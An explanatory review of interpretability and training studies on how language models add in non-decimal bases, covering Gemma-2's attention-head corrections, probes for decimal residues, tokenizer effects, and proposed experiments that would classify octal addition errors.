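In base 8, the heads might instead signal that the task isn't ordinary addition, while later layers do the base-8 arithmetic. The experiment with "2=2, 3=" makes this unlikely for off-by-one addition, because the heads' output is itself a shift. Ye and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment with outputs from base-8 prompts. They also left the MLP layers for future work, although their patching showed that some of these layers matter for the shift.

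It is also uncertain whether the model would give the decimal sum if the heads simply stopped working. In the base-8 test, the replacement outputs came from a decimal prompt, and during ordinary addition these heads together favour the correct decimal sum. The replacement may therefore have pushed the model towards 41 as well as removing the correction. Setting the heads' outputs to zero would avoid this problem, but Ye and colleagues report that control only for off-by-one addition.

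Even for off-by-one addition, the 18 heads are not the whole mechanism. On the ordinary prompt, Gemma-2 scores 6 above 7 by 7.17 points on average. On the shifted prompt, it scores 7 above 6 by 1.26. When the researchers disabled all the other attention heads they had left out of the circuit, the score for 6 was still higher by 0.56. The 18 heads thus recover

$$\frac{7.17 - 0.56}{7.17 + 1.26} = 78.4\%$$

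of the change, which sounds high but isn't enough to make 7 the preferred answer. Adding six more heads brings the figure to 89%, just past the point where 7 overtakes 6. Two of those six don't fit any of the three groups.

The range of models is also narrow. Ye and colleagues found similar groups of heads for off-by-one addition in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, though in Llama-2 the combined shift was closer to +2 than to +1. The base-8 results come only from Gemma-2, which gets about five out of six sums wrong when they require a carry. GPT-4 was far more accurate in base 8 in 2023, and a model that accurate may well use a different method from Gemma-2's.

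Finally, the proposed mechanism depends on solved examples, because the previous token heads record a mismatch between the answer the model predicts for an example and the answer given. A prompt that only names the base, like Wu and colleagues' addition prompt, has no answers to compare. The instruction might activate the function induction heads in some other way, or the model might use different components. One could test this by naming base 8 in a prompt without examples, disabling those heads, and checking whether answers like 43 revert to 41.

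## Where the decimal structure comes from: text, tokenizers and training tasks

Gemma-2 computes a decimal sum and then corrects it only because it learned circuits for decimal arithmetic during training. Nobody designed those circuits, so something in the training must favour base ten. It could be the text, the way the tokenizer splits numerals, or the task of addition itself. Researchers can separate these possible causes by training small models from scratch and changing one factor at a time.

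### Numbers and the company they keep

Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, using Llama-3's tokenizer. They then repeated the training, each time removing one kind of information about numbers. The table shows how well a linear probe could read the last decimal digit, *n* mod 10, from the number embeddings. The scores are Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

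| Training condition | Score for *n* mod 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text, context of 1,024 tokens | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible to one another | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible to one another | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| No number visible to another | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random | chance |

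In the harshest condition, the researchers replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the corpus frequencies. "25" then appeared about as often as before, but its placement was unrelated to the surrounding text. The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 survived, but the probe recovered no information. The spikes therefore require only a repeating pattern in how often different numbers appear, which presumably arises because people like to write round numbers.

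Readable residues depend on context. The researchers replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from elsewhere, in their original order, so the numbers kept their numerical neighbours but lost their original words. The score fell to 28.8, compared with 45.0 when the words were intact and the numbers were hidden from one another. A model seems to learn more about a number's last digit from the surrounding words than from the other numbers, and much more from both together than from either alone. However, the comparison is slightly biased against the other numbers, because swapping also fills the text with misleading examples.

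Since "25" is a single token, the model has to learn from usage that 25 has something in common with 35 and 45. In these runs, the decimal structure therefore comes partly from how people use numbers, not just from how they write them. Fu and colleagues don't identify which texts matter most, but dates and prices are plausible candidates.

With the original text, the probes scored 96 for mod 2, 64 for mod 5, 35 for mod 4, and close to zero for mod 3, 7 and 9. The probe for mod 5 scored lower than the probe for the last digit, even though the last digit determines *n* mod 5. A linear probe for mod 5 has to put numbers ending in 1 or 6 into the same class, which is hard if the embeddings place them on opposite sides of a period-10 circle. The small model apparently had a good period-10 feature and a weaker period-5 one.

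The scores also depend on the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, and on the network's architecture. Changing the optimizer from Muon to the more common AdamW lowered the transformer's score for mod 10 from 85 to 72. Two modern recurrent networks scored between 70 and 80. The LSTM stayed at chance until the researchers added residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it. Its scores then rose to 85 for mod 2 and 39 for mod 10.

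Fu and colleagues also finetuned two of the transformers on long addition. The one trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on randomly redrawn numbers. They suggest that readable residues help with arithmetic. They may well be right, but the second model also couldn't learn anything else about numbers from context, such as their size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the residues.

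### Tokens that wrap round at a thousand

Decimal structure may have sources other than text. Fu and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer from random weights on addition alone, and the result depended on the tokens.

Take 347,825 + 416,590 = 764,415, with three digits to a token. The last tokens add up to 825 + 590 = 1,415, so the model has to write 415 and carry 1. The other tokens give 347 + 416 + 1 = 764. Each output token is therefore a sum mod 1000:

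$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the tokens of the two operands and $\gamma_i$ is the carry, 0 or 1.

Dropping a thousand from a number changes some of its remainders but not others. Because 10 and 8 divide 1,000, the numbers 1,415 and 415 both end in 5 and both leave 7 when divided by 8. Divided by 7, however, they leave 1 and 2. So when a sum wraps round, a feature with period 7 needs a correction but a feature with period 10 does not. The models also use the same matrix to read number tokens and to score them as answers, so training pressure toward answer features whose periods divide 1,000 directly shapes the embeddings.

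Fu and colleagues trained models on operands of up to nine digits, with two random seeds for each of the two optimizers. Probes recovered the residues mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

They then restricted the sums to at most 999, so that each operand and each answer was a single token. Sums here never wrap round, so a period of 10 has no advantage over a period of 7. The spectra now differed from run to run, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, one seed suddenly generalised to new sums after long training and the other never did. The successful run suggests that a transformer can learn to add without readable decimal residues in its embeddings. This is consistent with the GPT-2-XL model that learned addition from scratch without short-period features.

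In another comparison, the researchers used six-digit sums and changed only the tokenizer. Three-digit tokens again produced the decimal residues, and six-digit tokens did not. However, the six-digit tokenizer has a million number tokens, so each one appears in training roughly a thousand times less often. The residues may be missing because the model learned too little about each token.

The formula also assumes that the tokenizer groups digits from the right, as commas do, but real tokenizers often start from the left. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* that Llama 3, GPT-4o and Pythia split 31415926535 into 314, 159, 265 and 35. With this grouping, the last token of a seven-digit answer is a single digit, which is the sum mod 10, not mod 1000. The pressure still favours the factors 2 and 5, but the tokens of two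 operands with different lengths no longer line up.

### Base ten or base one thousand?

If a model treats "825" as one symbol and carries at a thousand, it is odd to say it works in base ten. Zhou, Wang and colleagues describe tokens of up to three digits as roughly a base-1000 system, in which 825 is a single digit.

For a model trained only on sums, the formula above does not favor ten. The wrap preserves residues mod 8, 20, 25 and 125 as well as it preserves residues mod 10, because all of these numbers divide 1,000. One could test which base such a model uses by probing for these residues. If mod 8 and mod 125 were as readable as mod 10, the model would be treating ten as just one of many divisors of 1,000. Fu and colleagues report near-perfect scores only for 2, 5 and 10 in these runs.

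Models trained on text tend to favour ten. Probes on Llama-3-8B's embeddings recover *n* mod 10 perfectly but *n* mod 8 only partly. The tokenizer doesn't explain this difference, because it groups digits in threes and 1,000 is a multiple of both 10 and 8. The preference comes from the text, in which people round to tens and hundreds rather than to multiples of eight.

The number of digits per token affects how quickly a model learns arithmetic. Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters on between 8,192 and 524,288 problems, with one, two or three decimal digits per token. When training started from random weights, the models with one digit per token needed the fewest examples at every model size. The researchers attributed this to frequency, since each of ten symbols appears far more often than each of a thousand. When training started from Pythia's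 pretrained weights, all three token lengths performed about equally well.

They also tested the finetuned models on numbers longer than any in training. A model with one digit per token, trained on operands of up to ten digits, was asked to add 2 to the eleven-digit number 39682995318 and answered 3968299534. It had evidently dropped the final 8 and added 2 to the remaining number, which gives 3968299533, then added 1 more. The researchers attribute the extra 1 to a carry from adding 2 to the dropped 8. If so, the model computed the carry separately from the digit it wrote, as the carry experiment on Llama 3 8B also suggested.

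To add octal numerals, a model with three-digit tokens would have to carry at 512, since 777 + 1 is 1000 in base 8. Only 512 of its thousand three-digit tokens would ever appear, and nearly all of them would represent different quantities than in decimal. In this respect, long octal sums require more adjustment from a model with three-digit tokens than from one that reads single digits, which would only lose the digits 8 and 9.

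### Which carrying rules are easy to learn

Addition doesn't have to carry a 1. In base 3, one can count 00, 02, 01, 20, 22, 21, 10, 12, 11 and carry a 2 every time the last digit returns to 0. The digits then stand for quantities in an unusual order, but addition remains consistent. Other rules carry different digits depending on which two digits are added. Dawes and colleagues count $b^{b-2}$ rules that work for two-digit numbers in base *b*, or 3 in base 3, 16 in base 4 and 125 in base 5.

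They trained their small recurrent networks on all of these rules. The networks learned best when the carried digit was always the same. On six-digit sums, twice the length of those in training, accuracy was lower for rules with more jagged carry tables (a rank correlation of −0.87 with the table's fractal dimension). Accuracy was higher for rules with a larger share of three-number sums in which the order of adding makes no difference (0.89). Under many of the stranger rules, the order does matter for some sums of longer numbers.

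When the digits were just labels with no order, carrying 1 had no advantage over carrying another fixed digit. With digit embeddings in which neighbouring digits resemble each other, networks in base 5 were faster to learn the carrying rules that match that order. Accuracy on long numbers increased with the base, from base 3 to base 5, possibly because base 5 has 15,625 pairs of three-digit numbers to learn from and base 3 has only 729.

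Ordinary addition carries 1 in every base, so a model that moves from decimal to octal can keep the same easy carry rule. Its digit embeddings may help less. The digit circles in Llama 3 8B put 9 next to 0, but a circle for octal would need 7 there. Dawes and colleagues always matched the circle to the base, so it is unknown how much a mismatch would hurt performance.

### Training in bases 15 and 16

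If the task can produce periodic features without any text, another base should produce other periods. Fu and colleagues tested this with sums of up to six digits in bases 10, 15 and 16. The base-10 model had perfectly readable residues mod 2, 5 and 10, and the base-15 model had them mod 3, 5 and 15. This is some of the best evidence that decimal periods are not built into transformers. In base 15, the same kind of network learned to separate numbers by their residue mod 3, which most of the small models trained on text fail to do.

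The base-16 model had neither spikes at the expected periods nor readable residues. Fu and colleagues propose an explanation based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If two numbers share no common factor, knowing the remainders when an integer is divided by each of them is enough to determine its remainder when divided by their product. In base 10, for example, a last digit that is odd and leaves 2 when divided by 5 can only be 7. Adding last digits therefore splits into two smaller, independent problems, one mod 2 and one mod 5. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5. Sixteen is 2·2·2·2 and has no such split, so they argue that training puts too little pressure on the model to learn the smaller residues.

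This does not fully explain why a probe can't tell odd numbers from even ones. In base 16, a carry subtracts 16 from the sum of the digits, which leaves the residues mod 2, 4 and 8 unchanged. For example, 13 + 6 = 19 has the last digit 3 in base 16, which is odd because 13 is odd and 6 is even. These residues are nested, since *n* mod 8 determines *n* mod 4 and *n* mod 2, so a model can't split the computation among them. That would make them less useful as separate features, but it doesn't explain why the probe fails on parity.

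Periodic features also don't depend on a base that factors into smaller numbers. The Clock algorithm comes from one-layer transformers studied by Neel Nanda and colleagues. These models learned addition mod 113 with clear periodic features, even though 113 is prime and the problem therefore can't be split into smaller moduli.

A simpler explanation is that the base-16 model never learned to add. Fu and colleagues write that it "learns no better than random guessing", but they are discussing the probes, and they don't report the model's accuracy at addition. One of the runs on three-digit addition failed to generalise because of its random seed, so a single failure in base 16 would not be surprising. The absence of readable residues needs further explanation only if the model did learn to add, in which case it shows that a transformer can do base-16 addition without them.

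### The divisors of the base come first

Other experiments show that transformers can learn residues in bases that are powers of two. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to find the largest number that divides two given numbers below a million. Each digit was one token, so base 1024 needs 1,024 symbols. The table gives the accuracy on random pairs and the number of divisors from 1 to 100 that the model gets right.

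| Base | 2 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 30 | 420 | 1000 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 81.6 | 84.7 | 61.8 | 71.7 | 94.7 | 96.8 | 84.7 | 81.5 |
| Correct divisors | 7 | 13 | 2 | 9 | 27 | 38 | 14 | 7 |

About 61% of random pairs have no common divisor except 1, so the base-11 model did barely better than one that always answers 1.

Charton found that a simple rule describes nearly all the models' answers. Each model learns some products of the primes that divide its base, and answers with the largest of these that divides both numbers. For 30 and 45, whose greatest common divisor is 15, the base-10 model answers 5 and the base-2 model answers 1. The rule makes sense because you can tell whether one of these products divides a number from the number's last digits.

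In base 1024, the model correctly predicts the greatest common divisors 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The symbol for 192 doesn't show that the number is a multiple of 64, so the model has to learn this from examples, just as a text model has to learn that 25 and 35 end in the same digit. Evidently a model can learn divisibility in a base with only one prime factor, which weakens the explanation by coprime factors. But finding the greatest common divisor depends much more directly on divisibility than addition does, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

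Bases 10 and 1000 have the same prime factors, and models reach the same accuracy in both. For divisibility, it hardly matters which of the two a model uses.

The base determines what the models learn first, but it doesn't permanently limit what they can learn. After a long plateau, one base-1000 model's accuracy at recognising a greatest common divisor of 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within five rounds of 300,000 examples. The training data matter even more. When Charton included many more small numbers, the number of divisors the models got right rose from 13 to 48 in base 10 and from 2 to 43 in base 11, nearly closing the gap between the bases. Residues mod 7 and mod 9 are readable in DeepSeek-V3, which may have learned them in a similar way, but nobody has traced how it acquired them.

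### Calculating in one base with residues from another

A decimal model doing base-8 arithmetic may need a residue that decimal digits don't show. A task built on the Collatz sequence creates the same difficulty. The sequence replaces an odd number *n* with (3*n* + 1)/2 and halves an even one. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained models to take many steps at once. The steps start from an odd number, apply the first operation until the result is even, then halve until it is odd again. From 7 the path is 11, 17, 26, 13, so the answer is 13.

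The number of repetitions depends on the last binary digits of the starting number, or equivalently on its residues mod 4, 8, 16 and so on. The researchers trained one model for each base from 2 to 57, on numbers up to a trillion. The models for bases 16, 24 and 32 reached 99.7% accuracy. Every even base except 38 gave at least 88%, and every odd base except 33 gave less than 83%. Accuracy was 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3.

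Despite these differences, all the models learned the same classes of numbers in the same order. The base-11 model was nearly perfect on numbers whose binary form ends in 001 or 1011, and got less than 1% of the others right. These two classes make up 37.5% of the odd numbers, which accounts for its score. Here the task determines which classes a model learns and in what order, while the base affects how many it learns.

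In most odd bases, between 65% and 80% of the wrong answers were the right answer multiplied by a power of two. The model had tripled, added and halved correctly, but had stopped halving too soon. So transformers can learn to calculate with long numbers in base 9 or base 27, but they struggle to find a residue that the number's last digits in that base don't reveal. When Charton and Narayanan asked only for the two repetition counts, the models in bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 were always right, while those in odd bases kept giving the most common answer.

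To test whether the models could first convert their input to binary, the researchers trained 108 models solely to convert numbers up to a trillion from one base to another. Only eight reached 98%. Six of these converted from base 4 to base 2, 8 or 32, which requires only regrouping binary digits, and two converted from base 12 to base 24. Nearly all the others scored below 0.2%. The researchers call it a mystery how the odd-base models learn even a few binary digits.

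This result counts against the conversion route to base-8 sums, at least for a model that has to convert in a single pass. The experiment did not test conversion from base 10, but it did test bases 22 and 42, which like 10 are twice an odd number, and conversion to base 8 failed from both. However, the numbers in that experiment were very long. For sums of two-digit octal numerals, a language model could memorise the octal form of every possible result without learning to convert in general.

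## Which mechanism predicts which errors

A model's wrong answers to octal sums can be more informative than its correct ones about how it adds, because each way of adding fails differently. Most studies of bases other than ten report only how many answers were right, so many predictions that follow from the known mechanisms remain untested.

### Six ways to get an octal sum wrong

In base 8, 25+16 is 43 and 13+35 is 50. Six faulty procedures would give these answers instead:

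| Procedure | 25+16 | 13+35 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds in decimal and stops | 41 | 48 | Confirmed in Gemma-2, not counted in GPT-4 |
| Adds in decimal, then always adds 22 | 63 | 70 | Known only as an instruction that GPT-4 wrote for another model |
| Converts to decimal, gets a sum that is ten too high, converts back | 55 | 62 | Untested |
| Converts and adds, but doesn't convert back | 35 | 40 | Untested |
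| Adds columns, carries only from ten upwards, then removes eight | 43 (correct) | 48 | Untested |
| Adds columns, carries from eight upwards, but writes the decimal last digit | 41 | 58 | Fits some errors by Gemma-2 |

The answers 41 and 48 each appear twice, so a single error rarely identifies the procedure, but a few hundred errors would.

Conversion to decimal should be especially easy to detect from a model's errors. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* reports that most of Llama 3's errors in decimal addition are multiples of 10 or 100. A model that converts octal numerals to decimal should therefore often miss by ten. Ten is written "12" in octal, so this error would turn a correct answer of 43 into 55. A model that works on the digits as written would more often get the left digit wrong by one and answer 53 or 33, each of which is eight away from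 43. Anyone with a list of wrong octal answers could test this by counting the misses by octal 12 and by octal 10, without examining the model's internals.

### How often the plain decimal sum is right

In a base *b* below ten, the decimal sum is correct exactly when no column carries in base *b*. For two random two-digit numerals, the units digits can each be anything from 0 to *b* − 1, which gives *b*² pairs, and *b*(*b* + 1)/2 of these add up to less than *b*. The left digits run from 1 to *b* − 1, and (*b* − 1)(*b* − 2)/2 of their (*b* − 1)² pairs stay below *b*. The share of sums without any carry is the product of the two fractions:

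$$\frac{b+1}{2b}\cdot\frac{b-2}{2(b-1)}.$$

A model that ignored the base and added as if in base ten would be right only when no column sum reaches the base. For random two-digit sums, the probability of this is 36/64 · 21/49, or 24.1%, in base 8 and 45/81 · 28/64, or 24.3%, in base 9. In base 8, the model's score would fall to 14% with three digits and 8% with four.

GPT-4's 23.4% accuracy in base 9 matches this figure only by coincidence, because Wu and colleagues left out every sum that a decimal adder would get right. On the base-8 sums that Ye and colleagues used, such an adder would score about 64%. Accuracy in another base is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers sampled the sums.

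Uncorrected decimal sums can also contain digits that don't exist in the problem's base. If a model answered Wu and colleagues' octal sums in decimal, about 55% of its answers would include an 8 or a 9. In base 9, about 27% would include a 9. These figures assume that the operands were spread evenly over the two-digit numerals. A model that checked for invalid digits would catch about twice as many of these mistakes in base 8 as in base 9. This could explain better performance in base 8 regardless of how common octal is.

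Gemma-2's results confirm the basic prediction, since the model left the decimal sum unchanged in most cases that needed a correction. The question is still open for the older closed models, but Wu and colleagues have released those models' responses with their data, so anyone could count how many wrong answers are the base-10 answer without running GPT-4 again.

### Errors at particular digit pairs

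If a model computes a decimal sum and then corrects only some of its digits, its answer should be off by exactly the corrections it omits, which in base 8 are 2, 20 or 22. Gemma-2's errors in the units column fit this pattern, but none of its test sums needed a correction of 20 or 22.

Column addition with the wrong carry threshold should fail only at certain pairs of digits. Of the 64 pairs of octal digits, 36 add up to less than eight and need no carry, 13 add up to eight or nine, and 15 add up to ten or more. A model that learned to subtract eight when it carries, but still carried only at ten or more, would get those 13 pairs wrong and the other 51 right. A carry from the column on the right would lower these boundaries by one.

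The carry threshold and the last digit could also go wrong separately. *Modular Arithmetic* found that Llama 3 8B computes the carry at least partly separately from the units digit, so a base-eight prompt might make the model carry at eight but still compute the last digit in decimal. For 13+35, it would then write 58 instead of 50.

Gemma-2's errors give some support to this. When the units digits added up to 8 or 9, the model raised the left digit in 32 of 100 sums but fixed the units digit in only 16. When they added up to ten or more, it fixed the units digit in 14 of 100. The similar rates for the units digit count against the idea that an impossible 8 or 9 at the end of the decimal sum prompts Gemma-2 to correct itself. The model seems to adapt the carry to base 8 more readily than the units digit.

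A breakdown of errors by digit pair would test this properly. The closest published tables are from Ye and colleagues, who grouped their sums into three ranges of units digits, but a model could fail at one pair and succeed at another within the same range.

### Errors that grow with length

Conversion should get harder with every extra digit. For a three-digit octal numeral, the model has to compute 64 times the left digit plus 8 times the middle digit plus the last, and one error can change every digit of the converted answer. Consistent with this, almost all of the 108 small transformers that Charton and Narayanan trained to convert long numbers failed.

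GPT-4's scores with the step-by-step prompt only partly fit the assumption that each column has the same independent chance of being right. Under that assumption, its two-digit accuracy would predict 47% on three-digit sums in base 8 and 24% in base 9, but it scored 57% and 32%. In base 8, its accuracy then fell sharply, from 57% on three-digit sums to 24% on four-digit sums. If GPT-4's tokenizer groups digits in threes, as GPT-4o's does, a fourth digit also splits the numeral into two tokens, and the drop may have more to do with tokens than with conversion.

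Tokenization can produce errors that look as if they come from the arithmetic itself. *Tokenization counts* (2024) examined decimal addition in commercial models whose tokenizers group digits from the left. On problems with a mismatch in length, one model always got the fourth digit wrong, which is the first digit of the second three-digit group. As the paper argues, such a regular error suggests an underlying procedure, but the error depends on the grouping and is only weak evidence about the base.

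Errors would also grow with length if a model added columns perfectly well and occasionally slipped. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested a simple model of this for long addition. It concerns what the paper calls "close carries", which occur in about a fifth of the columns. At each one, the language model has the same chance *p* of making a mistake, whatever happened before. With *k* close carries, it avoids such mistakes with probability

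$$(1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a *p* = 2% chance of error at each close carry, it would get a 75-digit sum with 15 close carries wrong about a quarter of the time. For some models, the number of close carries before the first error matched the prediction from a constant *p*, although several erred less often at the last close carry. A drop in accuracy with length is therefore evidence of conversion only if it is steeper than these carry errors would produce.

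The relation between errors and carries is more useful for comparing bases. *Tokenization counts* found no clear relation between accuracy and the number of carries in decimal. By contrast, a decimal adder applied to base-9 numbers without correction gets every carry-free sum right and every other sum wrong. If a model's accuracy is unrelated to carries in base 10 but drops with the first carry in base 9, the problem is probably its carry rule for base 9.

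### Shared factors against familiarity

A model that converts has to work out the last digit of its answer from a decimal sum, and decimal features make this easier in some bases than in others. The features that Feucht and colleagues could reliably recover in Llama-3.1-8B together determine *n* mod 100. Since 5 and 20 divide 100, *n* mod 100 immediately gives the last digit in those bases, but for large *n* it leaves all seven possibilities open in base 7. In general, the number of last digits still possible is

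$$\frac{b}{\gcd(b, 100)},$$

where gcd stands for the greatest common divisor. For sums below 100 no information is missing, so the prediction is only that the model needs an extra calculation in base 7 that it can skip in base 5.

| Base | Last digits left open by *n* mod 100 | Correction for a carry in the units | Common in computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | +5 | no |
| 7 | 7 | +3 | no |
| 8 | 2 | +2 | yes |
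| 9 | 9 | +1 | no |
| 11 | 11 | −1 | no |
| 14 | 7 | −4 | no |
| 15 | 3 | −5 | no |
| 16 | 4 | −6 | yes |
| 20 | 1 | −10 | no |

Shared factors with ten and familiarity would both make bases 8 and 16 easier than 9 and 11, so Wu and colleagues' results can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations. Li and colleagues' results have the same problem, because they used bases 7, 8 and 9.

Tests in base 5 and base 20 would separate the two accounts. If factors shared with ten matter most, a model should add better in base 5 than in base 8, and better in base 20 than in base 16. If familiarity matters most, it should add better in bases 8 and 16. Comparing base 5 with bases 7 and 9 would be a further test, because all three are rare. Base 14 would show how much parity alone contributes. Researchers should use the same quantities in each base rather than the same number of digits, because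 there are only 400 pairs of two-digit numerals in base 5, compared with 3,136 in base 8 and 144,400 in base 20.

A model that corrects a decimal sum might also do better in even bases. When Ye and colleagues gave Gemma-2 addition problems with every answer off by a constant, it did worse with larger constants, better with even constants than with odd ones, and notably well with plus or minus ten. The correction for a carry is even whenever the base is even. Base 8 would then have an advantage over base 9 even though its correction is larger, and base 20, with corrections of minus ten in the units, might be surprisingly easy. However, these problems applied the same constant to every sum, whereas in another base the model must detect when a correction is needed.

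The familiarity account has some support from outside arithmetic. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for chord fingerings on guitars with altered tunings, and it did best with drop-D, a popular alternative tuning. With the step-by-step prompt, though, it got only two more of the 120 chords right in drop-D (25.8%) than in an uncommon tuning that also changes just one string (24.2%). Wu and colleagues also infer how often sums in base 8 or base 9 occur in training text from the uses of each base, rather than measuring it. That is reasonable, but it leaves the account hard to refute.

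*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) suggests a third explanation, carry structure. Its models learned to compute a single Collatz step, which takes an odd number *n* to 3*n* + 1, in bases 2, 6, 8, 12, 16 and 24. A digit is "carry-sensitive" if the carry it passes on depends on the carry it receives. Multiplying by three produces no carry-sensitive digits in a base divisible by three. In base 6, for example, three times a digit always ends in 0 or 3, so adding an incoming carry of at most 2 never causes another carry. Before training, the researchers wrote down which bases should need less data if carry structure mattered, and which if input length mattered. The three comparisons that could decide between these explanations, 6 against 8, 6 against 16 and 12 against 16, all matched the carry-structure predictions.

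Carry structure wrongly predicts how GPT-4's accuracy at ordinary addition varies with the base. A column is carry-sensitive only if its digits add up to *b* − 1, which is true of one pair in *b*. Larger bases should therefore be slightly easier, and base 8 should be the hardest of the five that Wu and colleagues tested. But without the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 did better in base 8 than in any other base except ten. Carry structure may still matter for long numbers, but it can't explain why GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11.

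### Letters as digits

Bases above ten need separate predictions. If a model adds in decimal when the problem is in base 11, its answer contains only valid digits but may lack a letter that the correct answer needs. For example, 34+26 is 5A in base 11, because the units add up to ten, which is written as A. A decimal adder would carry and answer 60. Decimal addition gives the right answer only if neither operand contains a letter and nothing carries in base ten. This holds for about 16% of random two-digit sums in base 11 and 3% in base 16.

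The evidence doesn't support letters as the explanation for the low scores in base 11. If Wu and colleagues' operands were spread evenly over the numerals of each base, about 60% of their base-11 sums had no letter in either operand, compared with 11% of their base-16 sums. GPT-4 nevertheless scored higher in base 16 with either prompt. It got 63% right in base 16 and 38% in base 11. Given an even spread, it must have solved most of the base-16 sums that contained letters and failed on many base-11 sums that looked like ordinary decimal ones.

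Both familiarity and shared factors could explain that. It also shows why tests shouldn't pool bases above and below ten. A model could correctly read the digit A as ten but carry at the wrong point, or apply the right carry rule but misread the letter. Scoring sums with and without letters separately would distinguish these errors.

### What a low score leaves open

A decimal circuit can be fully general within decimal, so failure in base 9 need not indicate memorisation, though researchers sometimes treat it as evidence of that. A model that adds by rotating period-10 circles can add numbers it has never seen together. It uses a procedure that depends on the base, as a pocket calculator does, rather than recalling stored answers. Wu and colleagues allow for something like this when they place reasoning and reciting on a continuum.

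They also find that conditions that make a task harder in its usual form also make it harder in the altered form, and they take this as a sign that reasoning transfers. For addition, a decimal mechanism would produce the same correlation. If a model reaches an octal answer through a decimal sum, anything that causes an error in the sum also causes one in the answer.

Low accuracy is also not enough to identify which circuit a model used. When Llama-3.1-8B named the wrong month, it often had the right sum, so a model can add correctly and still fail at the last step. Ye and colleagues warn that a model that is accurate on base-8 addition may be using an unintended shortcut.

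Written working weakens the inference further. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), some of the base-9 sums proceed column by column. One adds 4+5+1 to get ten in base 10, reduces that mod 9 to get the digit 1, and carries 1. A model with only decimal circuits could add in base 9 this way, even if it could not do so in a single pass, because it can use each written result in the next step. The paper also prints attempts that fail for quite different reasons. One repeats "11 mod 1+1=11 in base 10" over and over, and scoring would count it the same as any other wrong sum.

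### One sum, several stated bases

To get past these limits, researchers would have to run the same interventions on one model while changing only the base named in the prompt. Ye and colleagues did part of this by replacing the six function induction heads of Gemma-2 on problems in bases 6, 7, 8 and 9. They report that accuracy fell wherever the model had been able to do the task. But they never named the base in the prompts, tested only bases below ten, and did not examine the MLP layers that do the adding.

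A small-scale precedent comes from Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained three ten-layer transformers from scratch to extract a single digit of a number. The input is a decimal number *N* below 1,000, a base *B* from 2 to 30 and a position *D*, and the answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

In base 16, the digits of 255 at positions 0 and 1 are both 15. The models were 99.83% accurate on combinations of number and base that they had not seen in training. A transformer can therefore learn the last step of conversion for short numbers in many bases at once, including bases that share no factor with ten. The models had seen every base during training, though, so the result doesn't show that they could handle a new one.

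The formula suggests an algorithm that computes $B^D$, divides, rounds down and takes the remainder. Linear probes found the first three quantities almost perfectly at the token for *D*. The researchers then patched the information that the answer positions read from that token, replacing it with information from a prompt that differed only in number, base or position. The answer never changed when the number or base differed, but when the position differed, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. So the answer positions took only *D* from that token and did not use the quotient that the probes had found there. Number, base and position reached the answer positions by mostly separate routes and were combined late.

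The probes could recover much of the same information from the networks before training, so part of the probes' success did not depend on what the networks had learned. The same could be true when a probe finds a hidden 35 or 41 in a language model adding in base 8.

For a language model, the equivalent experiment could use two prompts that both contain "25+16", one naming base 8 and the other base 9. The tokens of the sum are identical, but the answers are 43 and 42. Researchers could copy activations from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, and see which layers change the answer from 42 to 43. If copying early-layer activations at the operands and the "=" sign has no effect, the model processes the numerals in the same way in both bases and applies the base afterwards, as correction requires. If copying the operands' activations alone changes the answer, the base has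 already affected how the model reads them, as conversion requires.

Steering would then distinguish the two methods directly. If researchers raised the model's internal sum by ten, the sum would go from 35 to 45 in a model that converts, which would answer 55, and from 41 to 51 in a model that corrects, which would answer 53. A column adder might do neither, since it doesn't need a complete decimal sum. Removing the neurons that add in decimal would show whether the model needs them in base 8. Repeating the test in bases 5, 7, 9 and 20 would show whether it uses one method for all of them.

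The main obstacle is finding a suitable model. It has to be open, so that researchers can intervene on it, and it has to add well in other bases without writing out its working. Gemma-2 gets most octal sums with a carry wrong, so it offers little correct base-8 arithmetic to study. A sensible first step would be to test newer open models with answer-only prompts and sort their errors by the patterns in the table of six procedures before patching any neurons.
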